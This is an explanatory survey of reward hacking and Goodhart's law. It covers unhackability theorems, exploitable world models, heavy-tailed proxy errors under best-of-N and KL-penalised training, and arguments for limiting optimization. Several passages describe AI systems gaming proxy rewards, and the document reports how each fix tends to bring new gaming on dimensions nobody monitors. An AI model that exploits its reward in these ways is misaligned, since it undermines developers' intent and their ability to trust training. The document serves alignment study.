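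If a linear function rises in some direction at one point, it rises at the same rate in that direction everywhere. Unlike max(x, 0), it can't be flat in one region and sloped in another. A designer therefore can't build a proxy that scores some behaviors equally and others differently without affecting comparisons elsewhere.

In another example from the paper, an agent moves along a line on which the true reward is a smooth bump and the proxy is a step. Suppose positions A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0, and proxy rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The proxy changes the ranking of the positions only by tying A and B, but it can still reverse the ranking of choices that involve chance. Suppose the agent can either stay at B or go to A or C at even odds. The gamble is worth 0.5 on both rewards, while staying is worth 1 on the proxy and 0.4 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these options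 in opposite order.

### Theorem 1

Skalse and colleagues prove in their first theorem that if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on the full set are equivalent. A set is open if the action probabilities of each policy in it can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The set of all policies contains an open set.

Skalse's summary gives a short proof for a larger class of policies, those that can remember the past. Suppose two non-trivial rewards, a proxy and a goal, are unhackable. Then some policy is best on both, and another is worst on both. An agent can flip a biased coin at the start, then follow the best policy on heads and the worst on tails. As the chance of heads goes from 0 to 1, both values rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum. So for any other policy, one chance of heads matches its value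 on the proxy, and one matches its value on the goal. Suppose these are 30 percent and 70 percent. Flipping a fair coin then scores higher than the policy on the proxy but lower on the goal, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. The two chances must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards order the policies in the same way.

Policies that respond only to the current state need another argument, because they can't remember how the coin landed. In a hallway, an agent that flips once walks to one end, while an agent that flips at every step wanders about. The proof for these policies is geometric:

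1. Take a policy in the open set. Small changes to its action probabilities can move its visit counts slightly in any direction that the environment allows.
2. For each non-trivial reward, a flat boundary separates the directions that raise the value from those that lower it. If the two rewards have different boundaries, some direction raises one value and lowers the other, and a small step in that direction produces a misranked pair. The same happens if the boundaries coincide but the rewards rise on opposite sides.
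3. Two unhackable rewards must therefore rise in the same directions at this policy. Because both are linear, they rise in the same directions everywhere, so they are equivalent on the whole set.

The match in step 3 has to be exact. A reward estimated from data will contain some error, and unless that error is one of the three harmless changes, the estimated reward is hackable even if the error is one part in a million.

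A corollary shows that the theorem still holds if we consider only policies whose value is within ε of the best, for any ε above zero, because this set still contains an open set. The disagreement between the rewards therefore can't be confined to bad policies that a decent training process would never produce. The theorem also holds for policies that are nearly deterministic and, as Skalse's summary adds, for policies sufficiently close to a given base policy. Developers who use RLHF often keep the model close to its starting point, which may well limit the damage but can't make the proxy unhackable.

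### Finite sets of policies, and a correction

The result reverses for finite sets of policies, which contain no open set. Theorem 2 states that for any reward function, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable with respect to it without being equivalent. One way to find such a proxy is to gradually turn the true reward into its exact opposite. Along the way, every strict preference between two policies must pass through a tie before it reverses. The reward at the first tie gives equal value to two policies that differ under the true reward, but it hasn't yet reversed any preference.

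In the two-room environment, suppose the true reward for staying in room 1 is 1.2 instead of 1. Staying put is then worth 1.2 and always choosing room 0 is worth 1. Lowering the reward to 1 makes these two tie and leaves every other comparison among the four policies unchanged.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem and calls the error a minor oversight. The 2022 version required only that two policies in the set have different visit counts. But if the set contains exactly two policies, the only possible tie makes the proxy trivial, so the proxy that the theorem guarantees doesn't exist. The same problem arises whenever all the visit counts lie on a single line, because a single number then determines every comparison and the first tie makes all the policies tie. The corrected theorem therefore requires that the visit counts are not collinear, a condition that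 is easy to meet. The two-policy case also contradicts one of the original corollaries, which states that a reward with no ties on two or more policies always has a non-trivial simplification.

Skalse's summary calls even the corrected theorem "unlikely to be very helpful in practice", because the unhackable proxy is essentially the true reward with a small change. Designers also can't freely choose which distinctions between policies to drop. Skalse and colleagues checked the two-room environment by computer and found that reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 strict orderings of its four deterministic policies. In each of those 12, only two of the six pairs of policies can be tied without making the whole reward trivial.

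### The cleaning robot

The paper's main example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, so the true reward is (1, 1, 1). But the owner asks only for the attic and the bedroom, which makes the proxy (1, 1, 0).

If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this pair is unhackable. A plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the first two rooms. It can lose at most 1 by skipping the kitchen, so the total can't fall.

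Slightly different numbers can make the proxy hackable. If the owner asks only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 on the proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but on the goal they score 1 and 2. A proxy that treats unequal rooms as equal can also be hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy (1, 1, 1) is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

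Now go back to the proxy (1, 1, 0) and let the robot randomize.

| Policy | Proxy | Goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean the attic half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 |
| Clean the attic and kitchen, and the bedroom 90 percent of the time | 1.9 | 2.9 |

The first policy beats the second on the proxy but loses to it on the goal, so the pair of reward functions is now hackable, as Theorem 1 requires. The third and fourth policies illustrate the corollary, because the two reward functions still rank them differently even though both policies are within 0.1 of the highest possible proxy score.

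But this proxy isn't dangerous. Any policy that maximizes it cleans the attic and the bedroom every time, so the owner gets at least 2 of the 3 available points. The goal and the proxy differ only in the kitchen, so when they rank two policies in opposite orders, the policies differ by less than 1 point on the goal.

A proxy of (1, 1, 0.99) is also hackable, but the owner can lose at most 0.01 from a misranking. Suppose instead that the kitchen contains something fragile, so that cleaning it is worth −100. A robot that maximizes (1, 1, 0) gets the same reward whether or not it cleans the kitchen, so it may clean it and leave the owner with −98. Both pairs count as hackable, even though the possible loss is 0.01 in one and 100 in the other.

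### Which kind of failure is this?

The definition of hackability mentions only two rewards and a set of policies. It contains no agent with aims of its own, no distribution of noise and no account of how the proxy came to differ from the goal. The same numbers can therefore arise from any of the four kinds of failure. Here are four ways in which the owner could end up with the proxy (1, 1, 0):

- The owner estimated what each room was worth from a few noisy ratings, and the kitchen's estimate happened to come out at 0. This is regressional failure.
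- The kitchen was already spotless whenever the owner collected data, so cleaning it added nothing. After a dinner party it does. This is extremal failure.
- The owner noticed that houses with clean attics and bedrooms also had clean kitchens, because tidy people clean everything, and expected the kitchen to take care of itself. This is causal failure.
- A company that sells kitchen cleaning supplied the ratings and marked the kitchen as worthless, knowing how the owner would use them. This is adversarial failure.

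The theorem's conclusion is the same in each case, but the remedies have little in common. More ratings from the same company would fix the first problem but do nothing about the fourth.

Only some of the paper's examples of "reward hacking" involve a deliberate exploiter, though the phrase suggests one. Some universities reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective in the rankings, and they know how the rankings work. But an electronic circuit designed by simulated evolution, which picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own, had no aims and no knowledge of the test. Skalse and colleagues cite Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms as related work but don't assign their theorem to any of them. This seems right, because all four mechanisms can produce the disagreement the theorem describes, and it takes further evidence to tell which one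 did.

### The caveats and the advice

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It is symmetric, so it counts behaviors with a low proxy score and high true value as readily as the reverse. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward ranks solving climate change too low. They add that simple behaviors of this kind can matter, because a system may find them early in training, which makes the proxy look trustworthy, and then abandon them as optimization continues. They also write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

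They suggest relaxing the definition either by ignoring misranked pairs whose true values differ by less than some threshold, or by weighting each pair by how likely it is to come up in training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from later work, which considers only proxies that correlate with the goal and depends on whether optimizing them does worse than a reference policy.

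Their advice is much stronger than their caveats. They write that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". They recommend using them only to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, and then validating the policy before deployment. They also argue that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to broad human values, so designers must encode those values in full or risk hacking. As alternatives, they mention imitation learning and quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of options instead of maximizing.

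The first half of the quoted sentence follows from the theorem, since a learned reward will almost never match the true one exactly, but the second half does not. The proxy (1, 1, 0.99) is hackable, yet the robot's owner could let the robot optimize it fully and lose at most a hundredth of a point. To conclude that a proxy is unsafe, we need another premise about how large the misrankings are or how likely training is to reach them, and the paper provides neither. Its introduction acknowledges that the conservative definitions weaken this conclusion.

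The early evidence also fits the caveats better than the advice. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested hand-built proxies in nine settings and found reward hacking in five. None of the proxies was meant to be equivalent to the goal, so all nine were presumably hackable by the theorem's standard. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care, but that claim has held up less well since. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes hacking as persisting across model generations, with each fix tending to bring new gaming on dimensions nobody was monitoring.

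Later work on learned rewards supports the advice better. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models that have a low error on their data but still lead to a policy far worse than the best one available. This happens mainly because optimization moves the policy toward behavior that was rare in the data, which is extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. The paper also proves that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees a small worst-case loss, so a learned reward can be safe to optimize, but it is hard to know how low the error must be. According to a forum post about the paper, many learning methods have no such worst-case guarantee for large classes of realistic data. The post adds that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that nobody has yet determined how many of the errors seen in RLHF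 come from this source.

The outcome also depends on how hard the developer optimizes. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which the true reward has at most one turning point as optimization against the proxy increases. The true reward might rise throughout, fall throughout, or rise up to a "hacking threshold" and then fall. In the last case, stopping before the threshold would be safe even though the proxy is hackable, but a developer who can't measure the true reward may not know where the threshold is.

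*STARC* proposes ways to measure the distance between reward functions that bound the size of the loss. Subtracting one reward function from another is a bad way to compare them, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 produces a large difference but changes no rankings, while a tiny reward and its negative differ very little but rank policies in opposite orders. The paper's measures first remove the three harmless changes and then compute the distance between what remains. A small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss over all pairs of policies, and a lower bound ensures that a large distance reflects a real risk. By this standard, (1, 1, 0.99) is very close to (1, 1, 1), which seems more useful to know than that the pair is hackable. But the calculation requires the true reward, so it helps researchers who test learning methods more than a developer who has only the proxy.

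### Comparison with Gibbard–Satterthwaite

Both impossibility theorems are existence claims, and each has exceptions that nobody wants. Beyond this they have less in common than their reputations suggest.

| | Gibbard–Satterthwaite | Unhackability theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The guaranteed failure | Some voter gains by misreporting | Two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders |
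| Who benefits from it | The voter | Possibly nobody |
| The exceptions | A dictator, or at most two possible winners | A trivial reward, or equivalent rewards |
| A restriction that avoids it | Single-peaked preferences | A finite set of policies |
| The effect of allowing chance | Permits some new strategy-proof rules, such as random dictatorship | Makes some unhackable pairs hackable |

For our purposes, the most important difference is who benefits. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem is about voters who have preferences, while the unhackability theorem compares two ways of scoring policies and holds even if nothing in the system has preferences.

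The mathematics also differs in the effect of chance. Random dictatorship is strategy-proof because a voter's ballot affects the outcome only if it is drawn, and an honest ballot is then best. For the cleaning robot, randomizing adds plans between the all-or-nothing ones, and the two rewards rank some of them differently.

There seems to be no proof deriving either theorem from the other. Neither the 2022 paper nor the 2026 correction cites Gibbard or Satterthwaite. Some work on AI training uses the voting theorem, but for a different purpose. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive from it a limit on strategy-proof RLHF, where the strategic agents are human labelers. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) applies Gibbard's theorem to several people who show a robot what they want through their own actions. It finds that the impossibility can be avoided when the demonstrations have real consequences,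 because a person who demonstrates a false preference then has to live with the result. In both cases, people misreport their preferences to a system that would otherwise serve them. The unhackability theorem takes two reward functions as given, regardless of where they came from.

### Wrong world models and safe horizons

The 2022 theorem compares two rewards in one environment. But an agent can also have the right reward and be wrong about how its environment works. Many systems plan inside a world model, a learned approximation of how the environment responds to actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if, under the same reward, some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment.

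The paper proves a counterpart to Theorem 1. On any set of policies that contains an open set, a world model is exploitable unless it is equivalent to the real environment or one of the two is trivial. The same holds for nearly optimal policies. Value isn't linear in the probabilities that make up a world model, so the old proof doesn't apply. The new proof compares the directions in which value increases fastest in the world model and in the real environment. If these directions differ at some policy, a small step can raise one value and lower the other. If they are the same at every policy, the two values rank all policies in the same order. This argument also works for rewards, so the 2022 theorem is a special case.

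The two problems are still not interchangeable. Given any exploitable world model, we can construct a proxy reward that misranks the same two policies in the real environment. But for some hackable proxies, no world model causes the same mistake. Suppose the goal rewards one action and the proxy rewards another, regardless of the state. These rewards are hackable, but no error in the world model could reproduce the misranking, because the value of a policy doesn't depend on where its actions lead.

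Theorem 2 has no counterpart for world models, even with the corrected condition. The paper's counterexample has three policies. One earns the reward at every step whatever the world is like, one never earns it, and the third always falls in between. All world models are equivalent on this set, so no interesting unexploitable pair exists. The lack of such a pair is not much of a concern here, because every world model ranks the three policies correctly.

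The paper goes beyond its 2022 predecessor by putting a number on the disagreement. It calls a world model ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the model and the real environment each prefer a different one by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error, meaning the most by which it misjudges the probability of any set of next states. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. The model is guaranteed not to be ε-exploitable if this horizon is at most

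H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With an error of 1 percent and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps, about nine times as long, requires reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.01 percent. A rougher rule is that the horizon should be below √(ε/δ), which gives 10 and 100 steps in these cases.

The formula is the best possible in general, as the paper's example shows. An agent earns 1 per step until it falls into a state where it earns nothing forever. One of its two actions is safe and the other has a 1 percent chance of causing a fall at each step, but its world model swaps them. With an effective horizon of 11, the safe action is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so an agent that trusts the model loses 1. With a horizon of 101, the safe action is worth 101 and the risky one 50.5, so the agent loses half of the total from the same 1 percent error.

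Most world models will do better than this worst case. The paper examined two exploitable models with large errors at an effective horizon of 10, where no policy can be worth more than 10. The largest disagreements were 0.66 and 4.35, but the formula guaranteed only that they would not exceed about 8.8 and 8.5. The rougher rule gave limits of 81 and 64, which are useless because they exceed the maximum possible value.

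The guarantee also permits losses somewhat larger than ε. It excludes only cases in which both preferences exceed ε, so a policy that scores slightly higher under the model could really be worse by nearly 2ε. A shorter horizon helps only with errors about how the world works. The cleaning robot's proxy is hackable even though the robot acts just once.

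## Theorems about noise: when selecting harder stops helping

Another group of theorems gives the average goal value of high-scoring options as optimization pressure grows, which a designer can't work out just from knowing that a proxy misranks some pair of policies. Calculating this average requires a stronger assumption than the impossibility theorems make, namely a probability distribution for the goal and for the error (the proxy score minus the goal value).

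In the example with two independent normals, a designer might draw 1,000 candidates and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The highest of 1,000 standard normal values is about 3.24 on average. The proxy is the sum of two such values, the goal and the noise, so its standard deviation is √2 and the winner scores about 4.58 on average. Half of that score, on average, comes from the goal, so the winner's expected goal value is about 2.3, against 3.2 if the designer could select on the goal itself. The winner is still better than a random candidate, whose expected goal value is 0. Selecting by proxy from a million candidates would raise the expected goal value to about 3.4.

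*When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains the good result by how quickly extreme values become rare in a normal distribution. Fewer than 1 percent of the values that reach 4 standard deviations also reach 5. High scores therefore usually combine a high goal value with a large error. A score of 8, for example, is nearly nine million times as likely to come from a goal value of 4 and an error of 4 as from a goal value of 0 and an error of 8.

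### How rare, large errors undo the selection

Heavy-tailed errors remove this need for compromise. Suppose the goal is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its average is 0, and compare three kinds of error, each independent of the goal. The first is standard normal. The second is exponential and exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ. The third follows a power law. It is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The table gives the expected goal value of the options the designer permits.

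| Lowest permitted score | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.03 |

The power-law column falls for the following reasons:

1. To score at least 10, an option worth +1 needs an error of at least 9, and an option worth −1 needs an error of at least 11.
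2. The chances of these errors are 1 in 729 and 1 in 1,331. Good options are therefore 1.8 times as likely to qualify, and they make up 65 percent of those that do. The average goal value is 0.65 − 0.35, or about 0.3.
3. To score at least 100, the options need errors of 99 and 101. Both are about one-in-a-million events, and good options are only 1.06 times as likely to qualify. The qualifiers are almost an even mix, as they were before any selection.

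With normal errors, the same gap of two points matters more as the score threshold rises. Good options are 4,700 times as likely as bad ones to reach a score of 4, and about 590 million times as likely to reach 10. With exponential errors, they are 7.4 times as likely at every threshold, so progress on the goal levels off.

The power-law error has the smallest variance of the three, so a designer who chose the proxy with the highest overall correlation with the goal would pick the one that ends up useless.

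Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove this pattern in *Whether or Where?* for best-of-N selection, which samples N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. For bounded goals and independent errors, as N grows, the expected goal value approaches its maximum if the errors are normal, plateaus if they are exponential-type, and eventually returns to the unselected average if they are heavy-tailed. The tail of the error distribution therefore determines whether selection stops working, and the correlation between proxy and goal affects how soon.

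A goal with no upper limit could in principle keep up with the errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that it doesn't if its own tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's. Their proof divides the options above a high threshold into four groups by goal value:

- Options with very low goal values are rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error than the others.
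- Options with ordinary goal values all qualify at nearly the same rate, because the error's tail is almost flat over a gap of a few points. Their average hardly changes.
- Options with a fairly large goal and a fairly large error need two unusual things at once. With a normal goal and the power-law error above, a single error of 20 has a chance of 1 in 8,000, while a goal and an error that both reach 10 have a chance below 1 in 10²⁶.
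- Options whose goal value almost reaches the threshold by itself are too rare to matter, because the goal has the lighter tail.

In the limit, only options with ordinary goal values affect the expected goal value of extreme scorers, so it falls back to the average. The proof also requires that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for it, which is a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail.

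### Weak, strong and benign

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang grade such cases by the correlation between proxy and goal among the top fraction of options. They call the effect weak if this correlation approaches zero and strong if it becomes negative.

An exponential error with a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 gives the weak form. If the average error is a tenth of the goal's range, the goal's average rises to about 0.9 as selection gets harder and stays there. A power-law error gives the strong form, in which the goal's average rises, falls sharply and eventually returns to its unselected value.

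The correlation turns negative because power-law errors that exceed a threshold do so by an average amount proportional to the threshold. In the example above, errors that exceed x average 1.5 times x. Among options that score at least 10, those worth +1 must have an error of at least 9, so their errors average 13.5 and their scores average 14.5. Those worth −1 must have an error of at least 11, so their errors average 16.5 and their scores average 15.5, which is higher than the average for the better options.

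El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning from this for proxies with power-law errors. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, keeping fewer than about the top 49 percent may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about 14 percent, and safely keeping the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. But these limits depend on the goal being bounded. When they gave the goal a power-law tail too, but a thinner one than the error's, the strong effect began only around the top one in four million.

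Their numerical calculations also suggest that when the logarithm of the error is normally distributed, the goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high, although they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. The theorem by Gui and colleagues covers this kind of error too, and it implies that any second rise must also end, with the goal returning to its average.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) redefines the effects by what happens to the goal itself. The effect is benign if the correlation vanishes but the goal still goes to its maximum, weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the goal goes to its minimum. The same label can therefore mean different things in the two papers.

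| Goal and error | What happens to the goal | 2024 label | 2025 label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent normals | Rises without limit | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded goal, independent exponential error | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded goal, independent power-law error | Rises, then returns to its average | Strong | Weak |

Under the newer definition, "strong" means something much worse than wasted effort, and it takes more than a heavy tail to get there.

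### Errors that depend on the goal

Selecting on the proxy can do worse on average than picking at random only if the error depends on the goal. If the error is independent of the goal, an option with a higher goal value needs less error to reach any threshold, so it is at least as likely to qualify as an option with a lower one. Heavy-tailed error can erase this advantage but can't reverse it.

Majka and El-Mhamdi first consider a goal and error that are both normal but dependent. At high scores, each extra point of proxy score raises the goal by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points, where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = −0.4, the slope is 1.33, so dependence can help by making the goal rise faster than the score. They conclude that dependence doesn't change the benign result, but they assume the goal varies more than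 the error. With a still 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, and harder selection lowers the goal even though the goal and error are both normal.

Normal errors can also do harm when they vary more at low goal values. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1, but wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25. The proxy then prefers the right answer in 73 percent of pairs. But the best score among n normal draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so the best wrong answer gains on the best right one as n grows. It catches up at about

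n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)],

which is about 3,000 samples here. If wrong answers had a standard deviation of 1.5, it would be about 7. Beyond this rough crossover, more sampling makes a correct answer less likely, and accuracy eventually approaches zero. The reverse can happen too. If right answers score lower on average but vary more, accuracy falls at first and then rises, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* calls "reward grokking."

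Gui and colleagues prove a general version for normal errors whose spread depends on the goal's value. Selecting ever harder then leads to whichever goal value has the largest error spread, which can be the worst one. In their simulations, such errors made best-of-N do worse than random selection, including in one case where the proxy's ranking accuracy was still 0.83.

Heavy tails make dependence more dangerous. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which options with goal values near the minimum of zero tend to have the largest errors. As the threshold m rises, the expected goal then shrinks in proportion to 1/m² or 1/m³, depending on the tail. A lighter error tail makes the goal fall faster, the opposite of what the independent cases would suggest. In the worst result, from El-Mhamdi and Hoang, the expected goal falls without limit. Their error has a mean of zero and the same variance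 at every goal value, but a thicker tail at lower goal values, so checking the mean and variance at each goal value wouldn't reveal the problem.

These are all constructed examples. They show that the form of the dependence matters a great deal, but nobody has shown that real proxies typically have the harmful form.

### Penalties for leaving the base model

Developers who use RLHF usually train the model to earn more reward, minus a penalty for departing from the base model, rather than selecting outputs above a threshold. The penalty is based on the KL divergence. To calculate it, take the logarithm of each output's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the base model, then average over the new model's outputs. The divergence is zero if both models give every output the same probability. Developers hope that keeping it small will limit the model to outputs for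 which the proxy is accurate.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope can fail. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any reward target and any divergence above zero, some policy exceeds the target while staying within that divergence. Such a policy very occasionally produces outputs with enormous rewards. Suppose the reward follows the power law above, so that one output in a billion scores over 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs 1 percent of the time raises its average reward by about 15, at a divergence of about 0.15. A policy that produces an output scoring over a million once in every 100,000 outputs raises its average reward by the same amount, at a divergence of about 0.0003.

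With normally distributed rewards, the required divergence rises with the score threshold, instead of falling as it does with heavy-tailed rewards. Raising the average by 1 through outputs that score over 10 takes a divergence of about 5, and through outputs that score over 100 it takes about 50. The average of a light-tailed goal also can't change much when the divergence is small. So a heavy-tailed error can let the proxy reward grow without limit while the model does no better on the goal than the base model.

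Again, this shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow, which could let the goal improve too. They are more pessimistic about developers who hold the divergence fixed. But they also prove that if goal and error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected goal without limit.

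They then tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using one small and one medium-sized open model. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and had the medium-sized model score 16,000 responses written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that the medium-sized model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-reward inputs also found no enormous rewards. Using the best of these inputs 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of 13.35.

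This is limited evidence against catastrophic tails in those two models. Kwa and colleagues measured the reward, and the error is only part of it. They think a light-tailed reward is unlikely to hide a heavy-tailed error, but it could. Their search also covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

The independence assumption is a bigger problem. Light tails and independence together would rule out the declines that other researchers have measured when optimizing against reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the goal, and they give an example in which the goal is standard normal and the error is normal with variance 4 when the goal lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. High scores then come almost entirely from options in that range. The paper says the expected goal tends to 0, but the limit seems to be 1, because with a normal error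 the highest scores come mostly from the top of the range. In either case the expected goal stops rising, even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every goal value.

Best-of-N can't exploit rare, enormous rewards as easily, because it makes no output more than N times as likely as before. The policy that scored over 1,000 in 1 percent of its outputs had made such outputs ten million times as likely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, bound the average proxy reward under best-of-N. They assume that the chance of a reward above t falls at least as fast as exp(−tᶿ), up to constants, for some θ above zero. The average then grows at most like (log N)^(1/θ). With θ = 1/2, going from a thousand samples to a million multiplies the bound's main term by 4.

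They conclude that best-of-N avoids "severe catastrophic Goodhart behavior" under this condition, which allows heavy tails with θ below 1 but excludes power laws. The limit applies to the proxy reward, not the goal, so it rules out runaway scores but doesn't guarantee that more sampling keeps helping. By the theorem of Gui and colleagues, a bounded goal still returns to its average as N grows if the errors are independent and have heavy tails of this kind.

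### When maximizing the proxy is still right

Stuart Armstrong's post *All I know is Goodhart* argues that knowing its proxy is flawed does not by itself give an agent a reason to hold back, even if further selection can do harm. If the true objective is the proxy plus an unknown correction, and every possible correction is exactly as likely as its opposite, then the corrections cancel on average, and the plan with the highest proxy score also has the highest expected true value.

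For example, suppose an ordinary plan scores 4 and is worth exactly 4. Another plan scores 10, but the correction to its score is +8 or −8 at even odds. That plan is worth 18 or 2, which averages 10, so the agent should choose it. A larger correction, still positive or negative at even odds, would leave the average and the choice unchanged.

The argument fails once the agent knows that maximizing the proxy harms the goal. If the agent learns that the first plan is worse than the ordinary one, it can rule out a value of 18. The first plan must then be worth 2, so the agent should choose the ordinary one. Armstrong's example is a nail factory whose proxy counts straight pieces of metal. An agent that maximizes this count will make more and more pieces that aren't nails. The opposite correction to the proxy would make the true objective twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails,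 which nobody wants. People who worry about Goodhart's law already know that the correction isn't symmetric, and Armstrong proposes giving the agent this knowledge.

A related post, *When Goodharting is optimal*, argues that some behavior that looks like Goodhart's law is optimal, and that we fear it because we know something about the goal that we left out. Its example is a robot that is rewarded for each turn it spends in one of two squares, left or right, but doesn't know which. If it is 51 percent sure that the left square is the rewarded one and every turn counts equally, it should always stay left. But if the value grows with the square root of the number of rewarded turns, then over 100 turns staying left is worth 5.1 on average, while splitting the time evenly is worth 7.1. The robot can't know to split its time unless someone tells it about the diminishing returns.

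One bit of knowledge doesn't help much, though. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that an agent warned about one harmful plan may find another that scores well for a different bad reason. Armstrong also concedes that the restriction isn't enough to identify a good objective.

Armstrong's symmetry assumption differs from the one in the noise theorems. In the model with two normals, the error averages zero at each goal value, but it averages 2 among options that score 4. Armstrong needs the error to average zero at each score, which is true only after the designer replaces each score with a Bayes estimate. With power-law errors, this correction can change the ranking. In the example with goals of +1 and −1, an option that scores exactly 4 has an expected goal value of 0.77, and one that scores exactly 100 has 0.04. A designer who knew the error distribution would therefore choose the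 option that scored 4.

### From the theorems to a limit on AI optimization

Training never satisfies its objective exactly, because data, computing power and model size are finite, and no written objective captures everything developers want. *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses these results to argue that the resulting error leads to strong Goodhart unless the error has a thinner tail than the goal. The paper considers this condition "unlikely to hold" for general-purpose AI, since the error can grow along the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out, and so calls strong Goodhart a "plausible default." Because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, it concludes that developers need a principled limit on optimization, such as stopping training early or restricting model complexity.

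It is hard to dispute that some error always remains, but strong Goodhart requires several more premises, starting with the claim about relative tails. The paper acknowledges that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions, but some of those theorems contradict the claim. A goal that is either +1 or −1 has no tail, so normally distributed error has a thicker one, yet harder selection pushes the goal to its maximum. Kwa and colleagues prove something similar for any goal with no upper limit, provided the error is independent of the goal and its tail falls off fast enough, though not necessarily faster than the goal's.

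The argument also depends on real systems having heavy-tailed errors. According to the paper, the tails are unknowable in practice, but neither that nor the number of neglected dimensions is a reason to expect heavy ones. The sum of many small, independent errors tends toward a normal distribution, so the total error will be heavy-tailed only if the errors compound or a few of them dominate.

Feedback is a more convincing source of heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated recommendation algorithms whose users grow attached to what they see, with a proxy that underestimated this addiction. Across 100,000 algorithms, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The highest goal value was about 56,500, but the algorithm with the highest proxy score had a goal value of only 986. They caution that the example isn't compelling evidence about practice.

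The available measurements are more favorable. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of tasks and reward models and found that tail failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. But they had only 32 responses per prompt, and one can learn little from N responses about what happens beyond the top 1/N. They prove that no finite sample can rule out a decline at larger N.

Errors that are independent of the goal can erase the gains from selection, but they can't do real harm by pushing the goal below its average. That also requires errors that depend on the goal and are largest where it is lowest. Reward model errors seem likely to depend on the goal to some extent, but it hasn't been established that they do so in this way.

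Finally, the limit matters only if optimization is strong enough to approach it. In a simulation by Gui and colleagues, one heavy-tailed error distribution was so close to normal that performance on the goal was still rising at 512 samples, although their theorem guarantees that it eventually falls back to the average. A developer might never draw enough samples to see that fall.

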